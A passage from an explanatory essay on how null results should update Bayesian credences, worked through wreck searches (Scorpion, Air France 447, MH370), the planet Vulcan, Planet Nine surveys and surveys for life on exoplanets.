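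Widening the prior can also weaken positive evidence. For any fixed measurement, however far from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect goes to zero as the prior on the effect's size becomes infinitely wide. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls this Bartlett's paradox.

A log-uniform prior without endpoints has infinite total weight toward both zero and infinity, so the size of the drop depends on how the limit is taken. If the prior runs from 10^-k to 10^k GeV and k grows without limit, the share below 1,000 GeV approaches a half, and a credence of 50% falls to 33%. If the upper end instead grows as 10^2k, the share approaches a third, and the credence falls to 40%. Other ways of extending the range can give any credence from 0 to 50%.

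Improper priors can still work well for setting an upper limit on a rate, which is perhaps why physicists fall into the trap. *Overcoming priors anxiety* considers a search that sees no events in a year. A flat prior over all event rates, up to infinity, gives a sensible upper limit of three events a year with 95% probability. The prior's infinite area cancels out of the calculation because every rate has the same prior density. But the limit assumes that the process exists, and the calculation doesn't test that assumption. A log-uniform prior that runs down to zero fails even for setting the limit, because it puts infinitely more probability below any given rate than above it.

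An infinite range causes no problem if the prior falls off quickly enough. The 1/m² prior from 10 GeV to infinity has a finite area, and exactly 1% of it is above 1,000 GeV. The original search lowers a credence of 50% to 1.0%, compared with 0.9% when the range stopped at 10,000 GeV.

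## Searches whose answer is known: lost wrecks and the planet Vulcan

Physicists seldom learn whether the parameter prior they chose was good. People who search for sunken ships and crashed aircraft often do, because the wreck is known to exist and finding it shows where it was. The planet Vulcan, which 19th-century astronomers expected to find inside Mercury's orbit, allows the opposite check, because it does not exist and every sound search for it had to fail.

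### How a search map works

According to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), the theory of optimal search began in a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. Analysts who apply it to a lost ship or aircraft first write down several consistent accounts of what might have happened, called scenarios, and weight each by their credence that it is true. For each scenario they simulate thousands of losses, randomly varying uncertain quantities such as speed and course, and record where the wreck ends up. They then combine the results in proportion to the weights to get a probability map of the seabed. This map is a parameter prior, with the wreck's position as the unknown parameter.

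The analysts then estimate the search's sensitivity in each cell of the map, which depends on the instrument, the terrain and the time spent there. After an empty search, they multiply each cell's probability by the chance that the search would miss a wreck there and rescale the map, as with the desk's drawers.

Suppose a wreck lies in one of three cells on a map, with probabilities of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Sonar would find it 90% of the time on the flat seabed of A and C, but only 50% of the time among the ridges of B. The searchers start with A and find nothing. B is now the most probable cell, at 55%, but searching it has only a 27% chance of finding the wreck. Searching C has a 33% chance, so they search C next and find nothing there either.

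| Cell | Before any search | After an empty search of A | After empty searches of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9% | 14% |
| B | 30% | 55% | 81% |
| C | 20% | 36% | 5% |

The probability of A rises after the search of C fails, although nobody has searched A again. If searches elsewhere keep failing, A will eventually be worth searching again. The prior credence that the wreck exists is 1, as it was for Sherlock Holmes and the pearl, so the total stays at 100% and a null result can only shift probability from one location to another.

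The weights are personal judgements, and not everyone in the field has accepted them. In *Search Theory* (2017), a profile published by the operations research society INFORMS, Lawrence Stone, a mathematician who worked on both of the successful searches below, recalls that the field's founder, Bernard Koopman, objected to subjective probabilities. Stone answers that the theory is hard to apply without them.

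### The submarine Scorpion

The nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion* disappeared in May 1968 on its way home to Virginia. Underwater listening stations had recorded an explosion followed by crushing sounds. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy combined these recordings with the submarine's presumed track and speed to mark out an area about 400 miles southwest of the Azores.

*Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes how the analysts built a map from nine scenarios, using weights supplied by other people. During the search, analysts on the ship kept recalculating, for each cell, the probability that the work so far would have found the wreck if it lay there. They averaged these probabilities over the original map to get the detection chance s, which they called the search effectiveness probability.

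The wreck lay within 260 yards of the cell with the highest probability on the original map (Stone later recalled 200 yards), but the searchers did not find it until October. According to the INFORMS profile, the sonar was poor, the team had trouble steering the sled that carried the instruments, and the one sensor that worked well, a camera, had a short range. An empty pass with such instruments should barely lower a cell's probability, and a crew that crossed off every cell it had covered could have crossed off the right one.

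The near-perfect hit is a limited test of the map because it is a single case and underwater recordings had already narrowed the search from the whole Atlantic to a small area. It does show that months of searching can find nothing even when the map's top cell is almost exactly right.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its last automatic position report and the messages that followed put the wreck within 40 nautical miles of a known point, a circle of more than 17,000 square kilometres. After two years of failed searches, the French accident investigators, the BEA, asked Stone and three other analysts for a map of the wreck's likely location (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*).

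The analysts combined three distributions. The first, with a weight of 35%, spread the probability evenly over the circle. The second, also at 35%, was a bell curve centred on the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 miles. It drew on nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The third, at 30%, traced recovered bodies backwards through estimated winds and currents. The analysts gave it the lowest weight because the currents were very uncertain.

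The wreck lay about 6.5 miles from the last known position. The distribution from past accidents put about 28% of its probability within that distance. The even distribution put only 2.6% there, because a disc of that radius covers only that share of the circle's area.

The analysts then accounted for four empty searches, starting with the one by aircraft and ships, which found no floating debris for almost six days. In their simulation, a failure that long was unlikely wherever the missing plane had crashed. They took this as a sign that their model of the search was wrong, and assigned a 70% probability that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. A location that the simulated search covered perfectly therefore kept 70% of its weight relative to one it missed entirely.

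Searchers next listened for the two flight recorders' underwater beacons, which transmit for 30 to 40 days. Ships towed hydrophones along the flight path, and the analysts estimated a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres to either side. They put each beacon's chance of surviving the crash at 80%, which gives a detection probability of 92% if the beacons survive or fail independently and 72% if they do so together. They gave the second case three times the weight of the first and arrived at 77%. An empty pass therefore multiplied the probability of any spot within range by 0.23.

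Sonar searches followed in August 2009 and in April and May 2010. The 2010 search started in a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had recommended as a 95% confidence zone after tracing the debris and bodies backwards. If we take that 95% as a credence and assume that the sonar had a 90% chance of detecting a wreck inside the rectangle, the search had a 14.5% chance of finding nothing there, and finding nothing should have lowered the credence only to about two-thirds. The wreck was well outside the rectangle. The group had calculated the 95% from the scatter among its own estimates, after removing those it considered outliers, so the figure did not account for errors the estimates shared. The BEA later released buoys in the area and found the currents too turbulent to predict with confidence.

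A false alarm also delayed the 2010 search. The French Navy reported that recordings from one of its submarines contained signals like those of a beacon, and the BEA sent a ship to the spot. The ship searched for five days and found nothing, because the wreck was 40 miles away.

*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, a paper the same analysts wrote soon after the find, gives the cumulative detection chance of the underwater searches as 0.41 after the beacon search, 0.45 after the first sonar search and 0.58 after the second. If neither beacon had worked, the hydrophones could not have found anything, and the final figure would have been only 0.29.

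The search had a 0.41 chance of detecting the beacons and a sensitivity of 0.77, which implies that roughly 53% of the map's probability lay within range of the hydrophones. The table shows how much of that probability should have stayed there after the hydrophones detected nothing.

| Assumption about the beacons | Chance that one pass misses | Probability still within range |
|---|---|---|
| Both certainly worked | 0.01 | 1% |
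| The analysts' estimate | 0.23 | 21% |
| Neither worked | 1 | 53% |

The wreck was within range of the search for its beacons, so when that search found nothing, anyone certain that the beacons worked would have given the wreck's true position almost no probability. The analysts were less certain, and their estimate left the position some probability. Their doubts also led them to draw a second map, which assumed that neither beacon worked. After all four failed searches, the probability at the wreck's position was at least 2.6 times as high on the second map as on the first.

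The BEA published the analysis in January 2011 and began a new search in March, starting at the centre of the circle and skipping only the areas that sonar had already covered. After about a week, it found the wreck in a high-probability area of the second map. According to the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), this search cost about €4 million, compared with €21 million for the three earlier underwater searches.

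Stone and colleagues conclude that planning the 2010 search without a Bayesian method delayed the discovery by up to a year. The statistician Alan Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, is less sure that the method made the difference. He points out that a Bayesian analysis carries forward only the uncertainties put into it, and asks whether an analysis that used the oceanographers' information would have picked a different rectangle. He adds that the same method would have missed the wreck if the analysts had believed that the hydrophones had cleared the centre of the circle. I think Welsh is right about the rectangle, but the method did help with the beacons. To use it, the analysts had to estimate the chance that the hydrophones would miss the beacons, and so had to ask what could cause that.

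### The doubt that repetition cannot remove

A beacon that is dead on the first pass is also dead on the tenth. Suppose that a searcher has a 50% credence that something exists, and that there is a 10% chance that the method cannot detect it at all. If the method does work, each search finds the thing 90% of the time. The probability that n searches all miss it is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

The second term soon becomes negligible, but the first never changes, so from even odds the credence approaches 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and cannot fall below it. A searcher who treated each search as an independent 81% chance of a find would soon become far too confident that the target was absent.

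| Empty searches | Credence if the 10% doubt is shared | Credence if every search is treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% | below 0.0001% |

In general, if the prior credence is p and the method has a chance u of being unable to detect the target, the lower limit on credence is pu/(pu + 1 − p). For a searcher who starts at 90%, the limit is 47%. Unlike the limit in the earlier example of a particle that might be too heavy to detect, this one applies even when the searchers are looking in the right place.

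In the Air France search, two failed passes were weaker evidence than the analysts' published rule implies. The BEA's reconstruction puts the hydrophone about 2,350 metres from the surviving beacon on 22 June 2009 and 2,000 metres from it the next day. Allowing for the hydrophone's height above the seabed, the horizontal distances were roughly 1,600 and 1,050 metres, both within the analysts' range of 1,730 metres. The rule multiplies a location's probability by 0.23 for each path that came within range, so two passes would multiply it by about 0.05. But both passes were listening for the same beacons, and the analysts' own figures for beacon survival give a probability of about 0.17 that both would miss, about three times as high.

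Once the wreck's position was known, the same figures could be used to estimate the probability that both beacons were dead. The prior was 16%. One miss within range raises it to 70%, and a second to 96%. Stone and colleagues also conclude that the beacons probably failed, citing a test in which a recovered beacon gave no signal even with a charged battery. The BEA describes the result as an abnormal signal and calls the test inconclusive, because nobody could tell what state the beacon had been in two years earlier. The other beacon was never found. The 96% holds only if the two passes were independent chances to hear a working beacon, but rough terrain or a hydrophone less sensitive than assumed could have spoiled both.

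Adding a different search method lowers the limit. If a second instrument has its own, unrelated 10% chance of being blind, repeated failures of both can reduce a 50% credence to 1%. Sonar was a different method because it does not need a beacon. Tests of the equipment also help if they cover the part that may have failed. The sonar crews picked up objects as small as oil drums, which was good evidence that the sonar could have detected an aircraft. Tests at sea showed that the hydrophones worked, but could not show whether the beacons did.

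### MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Satellite data showed that it flew south over the Indian Ocean, and debris later washed ashore in East Africa and on Indian Ocean islands. Nobody seriously doubts that there is a wreck. Australia, China and Malaysia scanned about 46,000 square miles (120,000 square kilometres) of seabed before giving up in January 2017 (Edwards 2026, *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*). Ocean Infinity searched again in 2018 and found nothing.

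Ocean Infinity then began a search of a new site of 15,000 square kilometres. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the search resumed on 6 December, for a total of 60 days. The latest campaign ended on 23 January 2026 without a find. AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026) gives the area searched as around 15,000 square kilometres, but that appears to be the size of the whole site. In June, when Malaysia extended the contract, its transport minister said 7,428.54 square kilometres remained to be searched, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). By that figure, the company had covered about half the site.

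Finding nothing in half of the site is evidence against the map, the sonar or both. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts had been 70% confident in the site, with the probability spread evenly over it, and that the sonar detects 90% of the wrecks it passes over. After the empty search, the probability that the wreck is in the site falls from 70% to 56%, and the probability that it is elsewhere rises from 30% to 44%. Within the site, the probability for the searched half falls from 35% to 5%, but the probability for the unsearched half rises from 35% to 51%, as it did for the next drawer of the desk.

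*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves that an optimal search plan's probability of finding a stationary target approaches one as the search time grows without limit. This holds for a wreck search only if the instrument can detect the wreck where it lies. If Flight 447's beacons were dead, for example, listening for them longer would not have found the plane.

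### Vulcan

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where an unknown planet should be. An observer in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on the night he received Le Verrier's letter. By 1859 Le Verrier had confirmed a similar problem in Mercury's orbit, an extra shift, and he proposed that a planet or a group of asteroids closer to the Sun was pulling on Mercury. Some astronomers now use similar reasoning to argue for a Planet Nine beyond Neptune.

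Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported seeing a small object cross the face of the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him and in January 1860 announced the discovery of the planet, soon known as Vulcan. For decades astronomers looked for it crossing the Sun, or beside the Sun during total eclipses, when the sky is dark enough to show faint objects there. Two experienced American observers reported unknown objects at the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could find them again. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory took photographs at eclipses between 1901 and 1908 and found no new body in them.

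The failed searches were strong evidence against a single large planet, which should have been visible during at least one eclipse. They were weaker evidence against a swarm of small asteroids, each too faint to see in the glare. Mercury's orbit was still unexplained, which gave astronomers a reason to think that something was there. Some turned to other explanations, such as dust near the Sun or a slight change to Newton's law.

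In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity removed the reason for believing in Vulcan by explaining the extra shift in Mercury's orbit without any additional matter. An example with invented numbers separates this effect from that of the failed searches. Suppose that, before hearing about Mercury, an astronomer would have given odds of 1 to 100 that a planet like Vulcan exists, and considered the shift 100 times as probable with the planet as without it. The shift brings the odds to even. Failed searches with a combined detection chance of 80% then lower them to 1 to 5, a credence of 17%. If relativity makes the shift just as probable without the planet, the factor of 100 disappears, and the odds fall to 1 to 500, or 0.2%. In either order, the searches lower the odds by a factor of five and the new explanation lowers them by a factor of 100.

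Relativity counts directly against Le Verrier's planet, as well as removing the evidence for it. A planet heavy enough to cause all the extra shift in Mercury's orbit would, together with Einstein's effect, make that shift about twice as large as the one astronomers measure. Relativity does not count against objects too light to disturb Mercury. Asteroids up to about 6 kilometres across could still exist inside Mercury's orbit, hidden by the Sun's glare, but astronomers have found none so far.

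## Surveys of the sky: Planet Nine and life on other planets

Le Verrier told an observer in Berlin where to look for Neptune, but the argument for Planet Nine gives only a range of possible orbits, and the planet could be anywhere along its orbit. Two of its proponents turned that range into a list of 100,000 possible planets, and astronomers have since worked out how many of them each survey would have found. Planet Nine is therefore one of the few missing objects with a published chance of detection. Searches for life on other planets need another kind of prior, because the unknown is how common life is.

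### A hundred thousand possible planets

Small icy bodies called trans-Neptunian objects orbit the Sun beyond Neptune, which is 30 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, or 30 times as far as the Earth. A few have very long orbits, with average distances from the Sun above 150 AU. In 2016 the astronomers Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown argued that too many of these orbits point in the same direction to be a coincidence, and that the gravity of an unseen planet keeps them aligned.

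To work out what sort of planet could do this, Brown and Batygin ran 121 simulations of the outer solar system, according to Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2024) in *Orbit of a Possible Planet X*. Each simulation had a different extra planet and tens of thousands of small bodies, and they compared the resulting orbits with those of 11 real objects. This gave a probability distribution for the planet's mass and orbit, assuming it exists. Its mass is probably between 5 and 8 times the Earth's, and its average distance from the Sun between 300 and 520 AU.

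Brown and Batygin (2021), in *A search for Planet Nine using the Zwicky Transient Facility public archive*, drew 100,000 imaginary planets from this distribution. They placed each one at a random point in its orbit, because the distant objects don't show where the planet is now. They estimated its size from its mass and assigned it a reflectivity between 20% and 75%. They could then calculate where each planet would have been on any night and how bright it would have looked.

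The list, called a reference population, works like the ten equally likely places for the letter. Each imaginary planet has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the detection chance s is the share of the planets that a survey would have found, and calculating it doesn't require an integral.

To evaluate a survey, Brown and Batygin also needed to know its sensitivity. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a camera in California, photographs the northern sky every few nights. Its images also show asteroids whose positions and brightness astronomers can predict, so Brown and Batygin counted how many asteroids of each brightness the camera had caught and missed each night in each patch of sky. From these counts they estimated the chance that it would have caught a simulated planet in the same patch. They then added the simulated detections to the real ones and ran their search software on the combined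 data.

A simulated planet counted as found if the camera would have detected it on at least seven nights and the software linked those detections into one orbit. Of the simulated planets, 56,373 met the first condition, and the software linked 56,173 of those. The only real object to pass every test was Eris, a known dwarf planet that happened to be on the predicted path.

### What three surveys did to the odds

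Astronomers have applied the same procedure to two more surveys. The Dark Energy Survey could detect fainter objects than ZTF but covered much less sky. Belyakov, Bernardinelli and Brown (2022), in *Limits on the Detection of Planet Nine in the Dark Energy Survey*, found that 11,709 of the imaginary planets crossed the survey's field and that it would have detected 10,187 of them. ZTF would already have found about half of those. Brown, Holman and Batygin (2024), in *A Pan-STARRS1 Search for Planet Nine*, added a survey from Hawaii that covered about as much sky as ZTF and, in much of it, could detect objects less than half as bright.

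| Survey | Share it would have found alone | Share found by this survey or an earlier one | Credence in the planet, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTF | 56% | 56% | 30% |
| Dark Energy Survey | 10% | 61% | 28% |
| Pan-STARRS1 | 69% | 78% | 18% |

The shares in the second column add up to 135% because the surveys overlap, so each survey counts only for the planets that it would have found and earlier surveys would have missed. Before Pan-STARRS1, 38.8% of the list had not been ruled out. Pan-STARRS1 would have found 17 of those 38.8 points, so its null result multiplies the odds by 0.57. If ZTF had come last, it would have added only the 6% of the list that neither of the other surveys could find, and its Bayes factor would have been 0.79 instead of 0.44.

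After all three surveys, the Bayes factor is 0.22, and a credence of 50% falls to 0.22/1.22, or 18%. A credence of 90% falls to 66%, and one of 10% falls to 2.4%.

The null results have also shifted the planet's probable position toward places the surveys would have missed. The median average distance was 380 AU on the original list, 460 AU among the planets that ZTF would have missed, and 500 AU among those that all three surveys would have missed. Most of the planets in this last group are near the far ends of their orbits, where they would be faint. Many lie in front of the galactic plane, the Milky Way's crowded central band, where stars hide them or the surveys took few usable pictures.

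Brown and colleagues still consider Planet Nine the most likely explanation. Without it, they say, astronomers would need new explanations for several features of the outer solar system, including objects that orbit the Sun backwards. Their view is consistent with Bayes' rule if their prior credence was high, since a credence of 95% would have fallen only to 81%.

They also question the 78% figure. Other assumptions about the planet's colour, size and reflectivity would change it by about ten percentage points, which would put the final credence between 11% and 24%. The origin of the aligned objects matters more. The simulations assume that they came from a disc of debris near the planets. If they came from the inner Oort cloud, a much more distant reservoir of icy bodies, the planet could be heavier, farther away and much fainter.

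Batygin and Brown published that alternative in 2021, before Pan-STARRS1 found nothing, but the reference population leaves it out. Suppose someone had given it a weight of 30% from the start, and that the three surveys would have found only a fifth of such planets. The detection chance would then be 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.61, and the credence would fall from 50% to 28% instead of 18%. The weight has to be what the alternative deserved before the searches. Raising it because they failed would count the same null result twice, the second time in the planet's favour.

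### Searches since 2024

Holman, Napier and Kurlander (2025), in *A Pan-STARRS Search for Distant Planets*, searched a larger set of Pan-STARRS1 data with a different method. They inserted artificial planets into the survey's lists of detections, rather than relying on asteroids, and checked which ones their software recovered. The artificial planets lay in every direction, at distances from 25 to 1,500 AU. The software also found 692 real objects, including 23 large enough to be dwarf planets, all of them already known. It did not find Planet Nine, though it would have found 75,769 of the 100,000 reference planets.

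Multiplying the two survivor shares, 0.22 and 0.24, would lower a credence of 50% to 5%, but this is valid only if a planet that escaped one search had the usual chance of being caught by the other. The two searches used much of the same data, and both are weak in the galactic plane, so a planet that escaped one probably escaped the other too. Holman and colleagues leave the combination to later work for this reason. Together the searches rule out at least 78% of the possibilities, so the credence should be at most 18%, but nobody has worked out how much lower.

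The list of survivors also helps astronomers decide where to look next. *A targeted, parallax-based search for Planet Nine* (2025) describes a search of a small field where the earlier surveys would have missed 8% to 50% of the reference planets, depending on the part of the field.

Planet Nine could also be detected without a picture, because a distant planet would slowly shift the orbit of Saturn. Astronomers know that orbit to within metres from 13 years of radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft, and they see no unexplained shift. Iorio (2026), in *Has Kronos devoured Planet Nine and its epigones?*, infers that Planet Nine can only be near the far end of its orbit. Most of the possible planets that the surveys have not ruled out are also there, so his result rules out few of them and should lower credence only a little further.

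### A rival orbit

The 78% applies only to planets like those on the list. Siraj and colleagues ran 300 new simulations and compared them with 51 distant objects instead of 11. They checked by simulation that each object's orbit would stay reasonably stable for four billion years, since an object on an unstable orbit would not keep any alignment for long. They fitted only the direction in which the orbits point, because they found no significant pattern in the tilts. Their best-fitting planet has 4.4 Earth masses, an average distance of 290 AU and an orbit tilted by about 7 degrees, compared with 6.2 Earth masses, 380 AU and 16 degrees for Brown and Batygin's.

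Only 0.06% of Brown and Batygin's reference population falls in the central region of Siraj and colleagues' distribution, compared with about 9% if the two distributions were the same. Both teams worked from the same clue, and their best simulations fit equally well when Siraj and colleagues restrict their analysis to Brown and Batygin's 11 objects. A parameter prior made by simulation depends on which objects go into it and which of their properties the simulation must match. Here, modest changes in both produced priors that barely overlap.

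The published detection chance therefore can't be applied to the rival planet. Brown and colleagues searched only for distances and motions that matched their own list, and warn that they would not have found other distant objects. Holman and colleagues searched more widely, but calculated their chance of detection only for Brown and Batygin's planets.

Brightness gives a rough estimate of the chance of detection. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects. Siraj and colleagues expect 60% of their possible planets to be fainter than magnitude 20. The three surveys together would have found about 94% of reference planets brighter than 20.5. If similar searches would have found 94% of Siraj and colleagues' planets brighter than 20 and none of the fainter ones, the detection chance would be 0.38, and finding nothing would lower a credence of 50% only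 to 38%.

Now suppose that an astronomer had given each of the two planets a credence of 25% and had given 50% to there being neither.

| Hypothesis | Before the surveys | Chance of a null result | After the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Batygin's planet | 25% | 0.22 | 8% |
| The rival planet | 25% | 0.62 | 22% |
| Neither | 50% | 1 | 70% |

The probability that one of the two exists falls from 50% to 30%. The rival, at first as probable as the original, becomes nearly three times as probable.

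Data on Saturn's orbit could reverse that order, because Iorio finds that the rival planet appears to be ruled out. But he calls his results hints, not constraints. The tables of planetary motion he uses were fitted on the assumption that there is no extra planet, so the fitting may have absorbed part of its pull into other quantities, and the true errors may be up to ten times larger than the stated ones. Someone who gives this method a 50% chance of being able to reveal the rival should only halve the odds for it, because doubt about the method limits the update, as doubt about the beacons did for Flight 447.

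Proposals for undiscovered planets continue to multiply, and each needs its own parameter prior and score. Iorio also discusses a Planet Y, with a mass between Mercury's and the Earth's, which its proponents use to explain a warp in the belt of objects beyond Neptune. *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System* (2026) proposes a "Planet X2".

### Doubts about the clue itself

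The prior credence p depends on the evidence that the distant objects' orbits line up, and that evidence has weakened. Telescopes don't search the whole sky evenly, so the orbits of the objects they find could seem to line up only because of where the telescopes pointed.

Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, found a way to test for clustering that does not depend on where the telescope was pointed. If an astronomer knows an object's position and distance and the size and shape of its orbit, the orbit can point in only two directions, one if the object is moving towards the Sun and the other if it is moving away. A telescope would have been equally likely to find the object in either case. If orbits tend to point in one direction, the actual orbit should be the one closer to that direction more often than expected by chance.

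With this method and a sample that had grown from 21 objects to 25, the significance of the alignment fell from 2.7 standard deviations to 1.9. Siraj and colleagues define significance by how much better the best-fitting alignment explains the data than no alignment does. If both figures follow that definition, the best-fitting alignment made the data about 38 times as probable as no alignment did at 2.7 standard deviations, and about 6 times as probable at 1.9. The Bayes factors are smaller, because they include a penalty, the Occam factor, that applies because an alignment could have had any direction and strength. If the penalty is about the same in both cases, the odds that the alignment is real have fallen by a factor of about six.

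That is a larger reduction than the factor of 4.5 by which the three surveys lowered the odds that the planet exists. The two reductions don't simply multiply, because an unseen planet might exist without any alignment, and Brown and colleagues cite other evidence for theirs. But an astronomer who believed in Planet Nine mainly because of the alignment now has much less reason to, much as general relativity removed the reason for believing in Vulcan.

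The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should improve both kinds of evidence by finding many more distant objects and by searching for the planet itself. Whitt (2026), in *Rubin Observatory begins 10-year timelapse of the universe*, reported the start of its main survey in June 2026. All the rival planets that Siraj and colleagues simulated are bright enough for Rubin to detect. Brown and colleagues expect it to reach all but the faintest and most northern of the remaining reference planets. If it covered four-fifths of them and found nothing, the 18% credence would fall to about 4%.

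Rubin has not yet found a planet, but it can evidently find distant objects. SLAC's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026) describes an object beyond Pluto, 2026 ED138, that Matthew Holman of the Pan-STARRS1 searches found in images taken between March and July, some of them before the main survey began. If confirmed, it will be among the largest dwarf planets in that region. Finds like this help in judging a later null result, as the oil drums on the seabed did for the sonar crews.

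### Priors over how common a thing is

Future telescopes will look for signs of life, such as oxygen, in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Astronomers will have many planets to check, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the unknown parameter is η, the share of suitable planets that have life. If η is the same everywhere and no sign of life goes unnoticed, the probability that N suitable planets all turn out to be lifeless is (1 − η)^N.

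In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) ask how many planets a survey must examine before such a null result becomes informative. They simulate surveys of 1 to 100 planets with no detections and update five priors on η. All five are beta distributions, with probability density proportional to η^(α−1) × (1−η)^(β−1). This makes updating easy, because each lifeless planet adds 1 to β.

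- The flat prior has α = 1 and β = 1.
- The Jeffreys prior (both 0.5) and the Kerman prior (both 1/3) give more weight to shares near 0 and near 1.
- The optimistic prior (α = 2, β = 3) is the flat prior after counting the Earth as one living planet and Venus and Mars as two lifeless ones. Angerhausen and colleagues warn that this is biased, since we could only have found ourselves on a living planet.
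- The pessimistic prior (both 0.005) puts almost all its weight very close to 0 or very close to 1, so that either nearly every suitable planet has life or almost none does. A few lifeless planets are enough to leave only the second option.

Across the priors, η has a 99.9% probability of being below 0.2 after about 40 lifeless planets and below 0.1 after about 80. With a flat prior, this upper limit is roughly 6.9/N after N lifeless planets, and a standard non-Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer.

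Planned missions may be smaller than that. The proposed Large Interferometer for Exoplanets would examine about 6 Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars in its basic version and 16 in a larger one. If it found nothing, the Jeffreys prior would give upper limits of 57% and 28%, respectively. For NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, with 17 to 20 planets, the limit would be about 25%.

### Fifty lifeless planets

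None of the five priors allows η to be exactly zero. They give probabilities for how large a share of such planets has life, on the assumption that some do. To judge whether any do, we also need a credence that η is above zero.

Suppose that, leaving out the Earth, the credence that η, the share of suitable planets with life, is above zero is 50%, and that fifty suitable planets all turn out to be lifeless. If η is above zero, with a flat prior from 0 to 1, the probability of this result is the average of (1 − η)^50 over that range, which is exactly 1/51. The credence therefore falls from 50% to 1/52, or about 2%.

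A flat prior is a bold starting point, though, because it gives 98% of the probability to shares above one in fifty. Someone who has no idea how hard it is for life to begin may prefer a log-uniform prior from 10^-10 to 1. If there are about ten billion potentially habitable planets in the Milky Way, the lower end corresponds to one inhabited planet in the galaxy. The average of (1 − η)^50 over this prior is very nearly

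1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) / ln(10^10)

The sum is 4.50 and the logarithm is 23.03, so the average is 1 − 4.50/23.03, or 0.80, and the credence falls only to 0.80/1.80, or about 45%. The null result from fifty planets in effect rules out the top two of the prior's ten orders of magnitude. The flat prior gives a much larger drop, as it does for a signal that might be too weak to see.

The gap remains even after a thousand lifeless planets. The credence is then 0.1% with the flat prior and still 40% with the log-uniform one, because the sum grows only as the logarithm of the number of planets. Lowering the credence to 5% takes 18 lifeless planets with the flat prior and about two billion with the log-uniform prior.

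The table applies Angerhausen and colleagues' priors, and the log-uniform one, to the same fifty planets.

| Prior on the share η | 99.9% upper limit on η, if η is above zero | Credence that η is above zero, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 16% | 0.4% |
| Flat | 13% | 2% |
| Jeffreys | 10% | 7% |
| Kerman | 9% | 12% |
| Pessimistic | 2% | 33% |
| Log-uniform from 10^-10 | 5% | 45% |

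All six priors imply that fewer than a sixth of such planets have life, but the probability that any of them do varies by a factor of about a hundred depending on the prior.

### Questions that fifty planets can settle

If there were life on more than a tenth of such planets, fifty of them would all be lifeless in at most 0.9^50 of surveys, or about one in 190. This limit holds for any prior distribution over the shares above a tenth. Someone who was 90% sure that more than a tenth of the planets have life, and 10% sure that none do, would have a credence of at most 4.4% in the first after a null result. The survey would fail to persuade only someone who had almost completely ruled out small shares beforehand. For instance, it would do little to persuade someone who was sure that the share was either 9% or 11%, because it can't separate the two.

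A survey that finds no life on fifty planets can't settle whether any other planet in the galaxy has life, because the same result is likely if life is rare enough. If one planet in 73 has life, a survey of fifty will find none half the time, and if one in a million does, it will find none 99.995% of the time. Even if 1% of planets have life, which would mean about 100 million inhabited planets in the galaxy, all fifty will be lifeless 61% of the time. The answer therefore depends on how much probability the prior gave to shares below about one in fifty, which the survey can't determine.

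Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Angerhausen and colleagues, though Balbi co-wrote both studies. They ask how many planets in the galaxy show detectable signs of life, and imagine a survey of every habitable planet within 100 light-years, about 3,500 of the ten billion in the Milky Way. Their priors on the expected number range from 10^-5 (one such planet per 100,000 galaxies like ours) to 10^8.

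If the survey finds nothing, the log-uniform prior hardly changes except above about a million planets, where the probability falls. Under this prior, the survey had only a 14% chance of finding life, so a 50% credence that life exists elsewhere would fall to 46%. Under a flat prior over the same range, the chance was 97%, and the credence would fall to 3%. Under a pessimistic prior proportional to one over the square of the number of planets, the chance was less than one in a billion, and the credence would not noticeably change.

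Those figures assume that astronomers could check all 3,500 planets. Balbi and Grimaldi cite an estimate that ground-based telescopes could check about 11. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of finding life would then be 0.4%.

The two studies sound so different because Balbi and Grimaldi's priors already exclude the large shares that Angerhausen and colleagues want a survey to rule out. The upper end of Balbi and Grimaldi's range, 10^8 planets, is only 1% of the habitable planets in the galaxy. Both studies are right about their own questions, but a headline from either could mislead a reader interested in the other question.

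A detection is less likely than a failure but would change the credence much more, as with the first drawer of the desk. Starting from the log-uniform prior, Balbi and Grimaldi calculate that finding life on one planet within 100 light-years would raise the probability that more than 100,000 planets in the galaxy have detectable life to above 95%. They note that the detection would be weaker evidence if life can travel between stars, because life on that planet might have the same source as life on Earth.

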